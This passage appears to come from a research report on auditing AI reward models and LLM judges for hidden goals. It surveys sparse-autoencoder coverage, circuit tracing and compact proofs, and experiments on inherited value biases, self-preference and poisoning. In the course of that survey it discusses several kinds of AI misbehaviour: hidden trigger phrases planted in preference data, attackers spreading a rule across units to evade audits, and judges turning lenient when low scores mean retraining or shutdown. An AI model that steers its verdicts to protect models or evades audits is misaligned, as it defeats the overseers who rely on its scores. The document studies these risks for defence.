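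Their explanation is that a dictionary has a fixed number of places. Training gives a place to a feature if doing so lowers the average reconstruction error, so a feature's value is roughly how often it occurs times how much error it removes each time. Suppose glandular fever comes up once in a million tokens of general text, and the word "often" once in 2,000. If both features remove the same amount of error when active, the one for "often" is worth 500 times as much. In medical exam questions, the disease might come up once in 10,000 tokens, which cuts the ratio to five. Even very large general dictionaries have such gaps. O'Neill and colleagues note that Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, could name every London borough, but a dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them.

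The listed features fit this account. The medical dictionary has features for infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), taste and the hair cells of the inner ear. The examples from Gemma Scope include "often", "get" and its variants, and the articles "a" and "an". A language model could predict from a written description when each listed feature would be active, and it did about as well for "get" as for mononucleosis. An auditor can therefore understand a feature completely and learn almost nothing about the model's medical judgement. One of the medical features appears to respond to the letters "lapse", whether the text is about a prolapsed heart valve or a prolapsed uterus.

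These results call for caution because O'Neill and colleagues had descriptions scored for at most 1,000 features, or 1.5% of a 65,536-feature dictionary. Also, about 183,000 of the 195,000 examples come from a single collection of medical entrance exams, and the researchers scored features on the same collection they had trained on, so some of the advantage may come from familiarity with one exam format.

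To examine what the dictionaries missed, O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map that predicts an SAE's error from the original activation. Error that such a map can predict probably contains directions that a better dictionary would have learned, and the medical dictionaries left less of it than Gemma Scope did. They conclude that the remaining error is smaller and mostly nonlinear, and that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires. The evidence does not support the second conclusion. A useless dictionary that always returned zero would leave an error equal to the activation, which a linear map predicts perfectly, so by this measure it would leave no nonlinear error. A more nonlinear error is compatible with a better dictionary, but it is not evidence that the dictionary has learned every feature.

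The gain in coverage is encouraging for auditing a judge that only grades medical answers, but an auditor of a general assistant's reward model would need a dictionary for each domain and have to read all of them.

### A direction that dominates the variance

An SAE can explain almost all of the variance in a model's activations and still miss much of their content. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces this to a few coordinates that take extremely large values on certain tokens. These values influence which tokens the model attends to, but can be nearly the same whatever the text is about. In the middle layers of the ten language models studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

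SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly. If *w* is its share of the variance, then

$$\text{share missed overall} \approx (1-w) \times \text{share missed outside the direction}$$

In Qwen 2.5 7B, one dominant direction accounts for about 99.9% of the total variance in the activations. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside that direction, which is roughly 890 times the error reported for the total variance.

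The dominant direction also distorts rankings of features by importance, which researchers usually measure by removing a feature and seeing how much worse the model gets. An SAE can rebuild the direction from one feature that points along it, or from many that point partly along it and cancel each other in other directions. Removing one of those many features breaks the cancellation and makes the model much worse, so the feature seems important. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no counterpart in a second SAE that differed only in its random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

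Delisle and Tan propose removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This made most of the top-ranked features reproducible in every affected model. In Qwen it also cut the error outside the direction by a third, though about 22% of the variance outside the direction is still unexplained. With or without the correction, only 44% to 68% of the features in a whole dictionary recurred from one run to the next, so each dictionary is one of several possible descriptions of the model.

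How much this matters depends on the model and on where the auditor looks. In Gemma Scope, the share missed outside the dominant direction is only a few per cent larger than the share missed overall, so the comparison with medical dictionaries probably stands. In its successor, Gemma Scope 2, the share missed outside that direction is typically 2.1 times the overall share. In Qwen Scope, a similar collection for Alibaba's models, it is 98.8 times the overall share, but only about 1.03 times when the most extreme 0.8% of activations are excluded. In Llama 3.1 8B, the extreme values occur mainly at the first token, and excluding that token reduces the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. A value head reads the last token, so a reward model built on Llama probably avoids most of the problem, although Delisle and Tan did not test any reward models.

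### Reading every feature in a small classifier

Marks and colleagues came close to a complete audit of a small classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could get every label right by detecting gender alone. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations and tested it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. It got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

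Their method for repairing the classifier, SHIFT, uses no labels that separate profession from gender. They used gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies, which gave a circuit of 67 features. They then inspected all 67 by looking at the passages that activated each feature most strongly and the words whose probability changed most without it. They removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

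| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed after reading | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

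A gender accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, so the repaired classifier had almost stopped using gender. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of profession and gender the classifier handles least well. Choosing features by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels, and an auditor looking for an unknown fault would not have such labels. The researchers also tried to read single neurons, but gave up because hardly any had a meaning they could recognise.

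No test on the biased biographies could distinguish a perfect profession classifier from a perfect gender classifier, because both would return the same verdicts. Marks and colleagues compare this to training on human feedback, where an overseer's approval and good behaviour may predict the reward equally well. An auditor faces the same difficulty with two judges that differ only on answers about Norvik, the invented hosting company. SHIFT succeeded because the classifier's features showed that it relied on gender, which could not be seen from its verdicts.

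The experiment also supports step 5 directly. Marks and colleagues' SAEs for Pythia-70M contain about 590,000 features, and the circuit they had to read contained about one in 9,000 of them. The problem with dominant directions probably doesn't affect their result either, because they trained their SAEs with a penalty on the total strength of the active features. In Delisle and Tan's tests, 95–100% of the most important features recurred between runs when the SAEs had such a penalty.

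But deciding between two professions is a much smaller task than judging an assistant's answers, and Pythia-70M has about 1% as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter reward model. At five minutes per feature, an auditor could read 67 features in under six hours, but would need nearly three working years to read all 65,536 features in a dictionary the size of SARM's, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built on an SAE. The auditor could again read only the most influential features, but would have to show that the rest have little combined effect.

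### Preference labels in 32 features

A judge's task might also be small if a few qualities decide most of its verdicts. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, tested this on seven preference datasets. They used a separate model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained an SAE on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. Each SAE had just 32 features, with about four active per pair. GPT-5 described each feature from examples, and a logistic regression predicted the preferred answer from the features.

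The researchers measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, the readable features averaged 0.672, and a reward model fine-tuned from a Llama with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.766. On average, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Three outside researchers examined the 47 features that significantly predicted preferences in five of the datasets and found all of them interpretable. Coverage by the third measure was therefore 100%, even though the features missed about a third of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

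Some of the features revealed faults in the data. On LMArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and users often preferred a toxic alternative. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the safety accuracy of a reward model trained on the data rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, on a test where random guessing gives 25%. In another dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The researchers think this was because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, not because annotators opposed it. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

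These features describe the training data rather than the reward model's own computation. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. A dictionary of 32 features is also too small to cover rare patterns. The features they list each occur in at least 4% of their dataset's pairs, whereas if a contractor planted the phrase "as the lighthouse shows" in 500 of 100,000 pairs, it would occur in only 0.5%.

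### Conditions that never occur in the sample

Many triggers would not appear in the audit data at all, unlike the phrase that appears in 0.5% of pairs. This is the most serious limit on all three measures, because each depends on the inputs the auditor has. Take the single unit that adds 3 points when an answer recommends a certain company and a trigger is present. If no audited input contains the trigger, the unit outputs zero throughout the audit. It adds no variance for an SAE to reconstruct and no points to the score, so the share of the score recovered is unaffected. SAE training does not reward a feature for it, so an audit could reach 100% on every measure, and a person could read the whole dictionary, without finding the rule.

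SAEs have also lacked features for ordinary behaviour. O'Neill and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chat data did. Refusal is a basic part of how assistants behave, and a researcher who studied only the SAEs trained on pretraining text would have missed it.

A dictionary trained on medical text may have a feature for glandular fever in a place that a feature from outside medicine might otherwise have taken. A general dictionary may therefore be more likely to have a feature for a trigger from outside the domain. An auditor who wants good coverage of ordinary inputs and some chance of noticing strange ones would need to use both kinds of dictionary.

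The operator can also watch the SAE's error while the judge is in use, since a badly reconstructed input is probably unfamiliar. This can catch a strange phrase, but it is less likely to catch a trigger that combines 20 ordinary facts, each with its own feature, especially if the unit adds its 3 points along a direction that good answers normally activate. The operator could also list the units that never became active during the audit and work out from their weights what would activate them. An attacker could respond by spreading the rule over many units that are active for other reasons.

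### Proofs that cover every input

A proof avoids this problem because it is derived from the weights and covers all inputs, including those nobody has tried. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could also run each model on all of them. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

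The models give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number that gets the most attention. To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues assume that everything the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible value. If the model's answer would still be right in that case, it is guaranteed to be right. The table shows the accuracy that three of their proofs guarantee and roughly how many arithmetic operations each takes.

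| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the model into its parts and check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on a result that if a model is right on certain simpler inputs built from the same numbers, it is also right on the full input. This proof takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input. The third takes even less, but its explanation is slightly wrong in places, and because the proof assumes the worst case, each small error lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a general way to grade explanations, because accurate explanations give tighter guarantees and simple ones give shorter proofs. Anything the auditor has overlooked lowers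 this grade, which is not true of the share of variance explained.

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still leaves up to 790,000 inputs on which the model might be wrong, and a trigger could easily be among them. With a model this small, the auditor can run all of those inputs. The guarantee also requires an exact definition of a right answer. Such a definition exists for the largest of four numbers but not for the proper score of an essay, so an auditor of a reward model would have to prove something narrower, such as a limit on how much one inserted phrase can change the score.

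Size is the greater obstacle. An 8-billion-parameter reward model has about 900,000 times as many parameters as these models, and it contains MLPs and a rescaling step that Gross and colleagues left for future work. Their main difficulty was that each simplified part leaves a small error with no visible pattern. Suppose each of the 64 block outputs in Llama 3.1 8B left an error of 0.1 points in the score. If the errors were independent, they would typically add up to about 0.8 points, but a proof has to allow for 6.4. Even in the tiny models, the worst-case error for one component was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. They suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case bounds. This might work for larger models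 but would give up the protection against rare triggers.

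## What a judge inherits from the general model it is built on

The tiny transformers in those proofs had learned only to find the largest of four numbers. A judge starts as a language model that can already write essays, code and conversation, and turning it into a judge changes little of that. A judging prompt changes no weights, and engineers often build reward models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, at a common setting, these matrices hold about 84 million numbers, roughly 1% of the model's size.

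The main objection to steps 4 and 5 is that the judge's computation may stay broad. If it does, an auditor who wants to rule out a hidden goal has to consider everything the assistant learned, including what has nothing to do with scoring. How much this matters depends on how much of the earlier learning affects the scores, which researchers have now measured for several traits.

### Freedom and love

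In the exhaustive one-token search, a Gemma-based reward model ranked "LOVE" first and a Llama-based one favoured "freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Christian and colleagues followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, testing ten leading open reward models on 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing in the world in one word and half for the worst, with slightly different wording each time. The researchers compared how the models ranked words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship").

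For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, which makes it unlikely that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question. The families' averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). With two bell curves that far apart, a random value from the higher one exceeds a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time. For the Gemma-based models, the ten top-scoring tokens, which matter most to a policy, included on average five communion words and no agency words. Even the Llama-based models averaged more communion words (3.7) than agency words (2.3) in their top ten.

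The results for the second dictionary, of moral terms, were less clear. On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the question about the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The pattern for authority, loyalty and sanctity was the same on both questions, which suggests a preference for the words more than for what they stand for.

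Christian and colleagues then looked at the base models themselves. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split between agency and communion in the probabilities they assigned to each word as an answer. So did the versions of both models from before any instruction tuning. To compare entire vocabularies, the researchers gave each token the value

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

where *p* is Gemma's probability for the token and *q* is Llama's. The first factor keeps out tokens that neither model would ever produce. If *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.6, the value is 0.44. If *p* is one in a trillion and *q* one in a million, the logarithms differ by 13.8, but the value is only 0.000007. For the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" came out highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" came second from the bottom, just above a pair of asterisks used for formatting. Across all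 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that the researchers tried, "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

### How long a leaning survives preference training

Existing reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own, using identical data and settings for each base model. When they trained on 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset suggested that offsetting the difference takes about 100,000 pairs.

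Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen 2.5 3B, leaned towards communion more strongly than the Gemma-based ones, and after about 100,000 pairs they still differed from both other families. One existing family of reward models, with Llama-based and Gemma-based members, still showed a clear gap between the two after more than 630,000 pairs. Its developers had kept the base model's output matrix and added a regulariser, a penalty that preserves the ability to write text. Christian and colleagues think this may have preserved the base model's leanings too, but they did not test the regulariser separately.

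The durability of the base model's leaning is less surprising given how little information preference labels contain. The 77,000 labels carry at most 9.6 kilobytes, while a model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 gigabytes. Few of the labels can concern freedom or love, so training leaves the base model's ranking of them largely unchanged. An auditor who read every preference pair would not find the source of this leaning. Training two reward models on the same data from different bases reveals it only as a difference between them, so the auditor would miss a leaning that both bases share.

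A policy trained from the same base as its reward model could inherit the leaning twice. If both come from Llama, for example, the policy's starting odds and the scores that train it both lean towards "Freedom". Christian and colleagues did not train policies on these rewards, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

The experiments show inherited leanings but no evidence of inherited goals. A judge whose goal was freedom would mark "freedom" down where praising it would make the policy less free, while a judge that only associates freedom with good things would not. The findings refute the idea that preference training produces a scorer from scratch. Part of the judge's content came from a much broader task, which makes it harder to argue, as step 3 does, that the judge contains only what its own task required.

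### What the verdict leaves out

A judge can also represent information that its verdict does not reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 50 generative judges on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks better. They trained a probe on each judge's activations to predict which answer people had preferred, and compared its predictions with the judge's verdicts.

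| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts, averaged over both answer orders | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| A probe on the activations | 0.846 |
| The probe, after removing nine surface features | 0.686 |
| The same, trained on shuffled labels | 0.507 |

The judges scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, although their median on the benchmark's easy questions was 0.89. The score of 0.846 overstates what the activations reveal about quality, because a rule based only on length does nearly as well (second row). When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and formatting, the probe lost about half of its advantage over guessing, but it still beat the shuffled control for all 50 judges.

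The gap is smaller elsewhere. Across eight benchmarks, the averaged verdicts matched human labels 62.5% of the time and the probes matched them 72.1% of the time. The probes helped most where length predicted the human label. On two benchmarks where it did not, they gained almost nothing or did slightly worse. The researchers also tried two sets of answers that judges scored one at a time against a rubric. The internal signals gave no advantage there, but this test is weak because each set had only 80 graded answers and the judges' scores barely correlated with the human scores.

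Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that an auditor could easily confuse. Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the judge's activations. It influences the verdict if overwriting it changes the verdict. The judge uses it if the judge relied on it to reach the verdict. This third claim is stronger than the second, because an edit can push activations into states they would never otherwise enter. Suppose a probe can tell from a judge's activations whether a man or a woman wrote an essay, and reversing this signal changes the grade. The original grade may still have depended entirely on the essay's argument.

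The researchers claim to have established decodability and influence, but not use. In 41 judges, they copied in activations from a run with the two answers swapped. In the typical judge, this began to change the verdict 58% of the way through the network, but a direct reading of the activations did not match the final verdict until 91%. Disabling a few attention heads reduced position bias by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a direction for length eliminated the length bias but left agreement with human labels unchanged, so removing a misleading cue was not enough to make the judges use the better information.

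Reward models showed a similar gap. The value head's scores correlated with human labels at 0.055, while a reading from the best middle layer correlated at 0.355, though choosing the best of many layers tends to inflate the second figure. The value head inevitably loses some information, because its 4,096 inputs can change along 4,095 independent directions without changing the score.

Ordinary-looking scores are therefore poor evidence that a model lacks some piece of knowledge, such as how developers use its scores. Finding that knowledge with a probe would not prove much either, because any recent base model has probably been trained on text about RLHF, and most of what it learned from its training text never affects a score.

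### Favouring its own text

A model that both writes and judges may favour its own writing. Early studies measured this by how often a judge chose its own answer, which confuses bias with quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model may be right every time it prefers its own answer to a much weaker model's, even if it always does so. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same criticism of win rates.

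A better way to measure a judge's bias towards its own answers is to hold the answer fixed and change the judge. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank that each judge gave its own answer to a medical question with the rank that a panel of other judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, even without knowing who had written which answer. Showing the writers' names reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding them, the obvious precaution, does little to prevent it. Removing the grading rubric did not weaken the bias.

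The cause of self-preference is less clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stronger bias for outputs that a judge identified as its own, especially on programming problems. Familiarity did not fully explain the bias, since some remained among outputs the judge found highly predictable. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested judges on material without stylistic cues to authorship. The bias was no longer significant after controlling for quality and each judge's strictness, but it appeared when the researchers labelled the material as the judge's own or another's. This fits a bias that depends on some sign of authorship, but it is hard to reconcile with the small effect of names in the medical study.

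Even a slight bias of this kind could matter in training. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to text in its own style, and a policy writes in that style half the time. If training favours high scores as strongly as in the earlier examples, the policy's share of such text rises to 60%. A constant bonus for a familiar style is enough to make the policy resemble the judge, though from outside this could look like a goal of self-preservation. The experiments on this bias tested judges that write their verdicts, so it is uncertain how much of the effect would remain in a judge that scores through a value head.

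### Knowing what a verdict will lead to

A steering judge would need to respond to information about the effects of its verdicts. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 fixed responses safe or unsafe, first with a neutral instruction and then with an added note about the consequences. One note said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be shut down, and a third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each judge flagged subtly harmful responses from two safety benchmarks.

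| Judge | Benchmark | Retraining | Shutdown | Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | HarmBench | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 |
| | WildGuard | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | HarmBench | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 |
| | WildGuard | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | HarmBench | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 |
| | WildGuard | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

In the largest change, DeepSeek-R1 went from flagging 33.1% of these responses to 23.3%, or about 15 fewer out of 150. The judges were consistently more lenient on HarmBench, but on WildGuard only DeepSeek-V3 was. Gupta and colleagues report an average fall of 2.2 to 3.5 points across both benchmarks and all response types, depending on the judge and the note. Their detailed results give a smaller average fall of 0.3 to 2.6 points.

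The researchers find it paradoxical that the promise of wide release made judges more lenient, since a careful judge would become stricter. But a judge that steered its verdicts to favour the model under evaluation would behave this way, because leniency helps that model in all three cases. So would a judge that became more lenient at any mention of high stakes. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need a note under which leniency harms the model, such as one stating that models with high scores will be shut down. A judge that was steering should then become stricter. The mixed results on WildGuard give some reason to doubt that the judges were steering at all.

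DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, and a keyword search of all 4,560 of its judgements under the three notes found no reference to consequences. The search can miss indirect remarks, but it shows that reading a judge's reasoning for obvious references to the stakes is an unreliable check. Averaging over several judges can also hide effects of context. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), some judges raised their ratings and others lowered them when shown the surrounding interaction between peers.

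None of this shows that judges recognise when someone is testing them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) distinguishes between a general model inferring that the user is trying to evaluate it and noticing that a question looks like a test item. It also warns that routine reasoning about assessing an answer can resemble either. Because judges routinely assess answers, it is especially hard to detect from their reasoning whether they are aware of being tested.

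A reward model's narrow interface makes it easier to audit the model without revealing the test. If the auditor uses the same texts that the model scores in training, the model cannot distinguish the audit from ordinary use, however well it can recognise a test. An auditor can rarely do this for an agent, because its surroundings are hard to reproduce exactly. The advantage disappears when the auditor writes artificial texts, such as 200 answers with 500 different company names, because a capable model could detect that they are unusual.

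### A thousand pairs of bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Replications have varied. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It usually appeared after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so stopping training earlier often prevented it.

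In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) looked for the same effect in reward models. They started with a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which its developers had trained on 26 million preference pairs. They trained one copy further on 1,000 pairs of medical advice with the harmful answer marked as better, and another on 1,000 pairs of financial advice. They then tested both copies on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model.

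The original model preferred the sound answer in every pair. After the medical training, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the other seven fields, among them law, careers and home safety. After the financial training, the figure was 97%. The change barely showed on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. The overall score fell from 83.8 to about 79, still above that of an unmodified Qwen-based reward model from the same developer.

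The reversal did not extend to every kind of question. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the two copies preferred harmful answers in only 17% and 37% of pairs. On the benchmark's safety questions, they lost 7 to 11 points, but their preferences did not reverse. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. They did not train a policy on the altered scores.

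The geometry of the value head explains part of this. A response scores positive when its internal vector is less than 90° from the head's direction. In the original model, the average angle was 77.9° for sound answers and 92.8° for harmful ones. Training on harmful pairs brought the two groups close together and left the harmful answers 1.0° to 1.4° closer to the head's direction than the sound ones. Training a third copy to prefer polite medical answers, using only sound answers, brought the groups almost as close together without changing their order. This harmless training on a narrow topic cut the average margin in favour of sound advice from 37 points to 3, and the third copy preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs.

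The effect of the thousand medical examples spread to other fields, which implies that the model represents the quality of advice in a shared way. If it had separate rules for medicine, law and money, only the medical rules should have changed. This shared representation is the kind of breadth the objection describes, but it is unclear whether it came from pretraining or from the 26 million preference pairs.

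Reward models changed more than their base models did. When Llama was trained on the same medical or financial pairs, the share of test pairs in which it assigned the harmful answer a higher probability rose from 25% to between 54% and 71%, depending on the training method. The comparison is imperfect because a probability depends on every word of an answer, while a score depends on one final vector. But it does not support the idea that a narrower output makes a model harder to corrupt.

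### Whether an inherited capacity reaches the score

In a fixed reward model, an inherited capacity matters only if it affects the scores, because the policy never receives the reward model's activations. An auditor can test for an effect by varying only what the capacity would respond to and checking whether the score changes.

A judge's leanings towards freedom or love pass this test, as does its preference for its own writing. Information about consequences passes it for some judges and some texts. The defender can fairly point out that none of these experiments found a judge that kept pursuing an outcome as circumstances changed. They show that general traits affect the scores, mostly as modest biases that an auditor can measure once someone suspects them.

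The reply is weaker for capacities that affect scores only under certain conditions, because a broader model can recognise more conditions. Suppose that a narrow classifier and a reward model each return a single number, but the classifier represents 50 features of a text and the reward model represents 65,536, the size of SARM's dictionary. Testing every combination of three features, with one text for each, takes 19,600 texts for the classifier and about 47 trillion for the reward model. At 1,000 texts a second, the classifier's tests would take 20 seconds and the reward model's almost 1,500 years.

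A capacity that has no effect on a judge's verdicts today can also start to affect them later. The original Skywork model's scores on ordinary pairs gave no sign that it might prefer harmful advice, yet 63 training steps reversed its preference. For a generative judge, a new prompt may be enough to change which capacities affect its verdicts. The developer has to repeat a known test after every change, but this takes little time. At the same speed, scoring all 799 of Puri and Prakash's pairs would take about two seconds.

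## Separating or shrinking the part of a model that does the judging

An auditor would have far less to explain if one small part of an 8-billion-parameter assistant did the judging and nothing else could affect the score. If no such part exists, a developer could try to build a smaller judge. Researchers have made progress on separating out the judging part and on building smaller judges, mostly with simple tasks and ordinary inputs.

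### Tracing a judgement through the network

Feldhus and colleagues examined the internals of five open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, to find out why a judge's verdict can change with the answer format. The models had five tasks, which were to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how positive a Yelp review was, and how good the answers in RewardBench were.

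For each task, the researchers built pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different correct ratings. They called one prompt clean and the other corrupted, and the clean prompt had the higher correct rating in half the pairs. They calculated the model's rating as the average of the numbers 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gave each. If the average was 4.2 on the clean prompt and 1.8 on the corrupted one, for example, they looked for the circuit that produces the 2.4-point difference.

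In Gemma-3-12B, the grammar task alone has about 1.46 million candidate edges between components. The researchers estimated each edge's effect with edge attribution patching, which relies on gradients, as Riggs and Brinkmann's search for influential features did. For an edge from a sending component *S* to a receiving component *R*, the estimate is

$$(S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla R$$

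The bracketed term is the change in the sender's output between the two prompts, and $\nabla R$ is how strongly the rating responds to a small change at the receiver. One backward pass computes all the gradients. The researchers used a version that also covers edges between different token positions, because a judge often has to compare passages that are far apart.

They then checked the estimates by restoring the top-ranked edges during a run on the corrupted prompt. If restoring 200 edges raises the rating from 1.8 to 4.1, the circuit has recovered 2.3 points of the 2.4-point difference, or 96%. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in the median pair. For Gemma-3-27B on RewardBench, five edges were enough. Randomly chosen edges recovered almost none of the difference.

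The four exceptions came from two models. In Gemma-3-12B, 200 edges recovered almost nothing on RewardBench and Yelp. In Llama-3.1-8B, recovery rose slowly on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on Yelp it peaked at about 40% and then fell.

### The shared evaluator and its branches

To explain the inconsistent verdicts, the researchers traced a second circuit for each task, using prompts that asked for a label such as "Yes" or "No" instead of a rating. They call the edges common to both circuits the latent evaluator, and the remaining edges form branches that turn the judgement into a particular format. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B's grammar circuits, three belonged to both circuits, nine only to the rating circuit and five only to the label circuit.

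If the latent evaluator's activations encode the judgement, copying them from a prompt that deserves the top rating into another prompt should change a "No" to a "Yes". In Qwen2.5-7B this worked in at least 99% of pairs on three of the tasks with plenty of pairs, and in 66% on Yelp. Results for the other models were mixed. Gemma-3-27B's verdict changed in 97% of the sentence-similarity pairs but in only about 1% of the Yelp pairs. Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the branches, though they accept that the shared activations might depend on the format in those cases. The evidence that the same evaluator is used for every format is therefore strong for Qwen2.5-7B and weaker for the other models.

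The researchers also asked whether the evaluator does anything besides judging. Removing its edges destroyed the models' ratings. They then switched off every component that sends information along those edges and tested the models on factual questions. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen components elsewhere in the model. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions about clinical medicine that the models answered correctly.

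| Model | Components in the evaluator | Intact model | Without the evaluator | Without a random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 head, 9 MLPs | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 MLPs | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3 heads, 4 MLPs | 79 | 18 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 MLPs | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 MLPs | 79 | 82 | 80 |

In four of the five models, switching off the evaluator did less damage than switching off a random set of components, and Feldhus and colleagues call these four models modular. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, the evaluator overlaps heavily with the circuits that recall facts, and switching off the evaluator's three heads alone caused a 16-point drop.

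However, doing less damage than removing a random set is an easy test to pass, because a random set can include a component that nearly everything depends on. In Qwen2.5-14B, where each random set contained just two MLPs, the standard deviation of accuracy across the three trials was 31 points. Removing the evaluator from Qwen2.5-7B lowered its clinical knowledge score by 30 points, so those components evidently do more than judge.

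### Why a sufficient circuit does not rule out other influences

The 200 edges are enough to change the rating, but they can't judge anything alone, because the run on the corrupted prompt supplies every other activation. The eight MLPs they connect in Llama-3.1-8B's evaluator also contain about 1.4 billion parameters, and a list of edges doesn't explain what those parameters compute.

The method also finds only what differs between the two prompts in a pair, so it misses dormant triggers, as SAEs do, and can miss a bias that is active on both prompts. For example, a component that adds half a point to every rating turns 4.2 and 1.8 into 4.7 and 2.3, but the difference stays at 2.4. The researchers used between 100 and 500 pairs for each task and reported the median, which can be close to 100% even if the circuit fails on nearly half the pairs.

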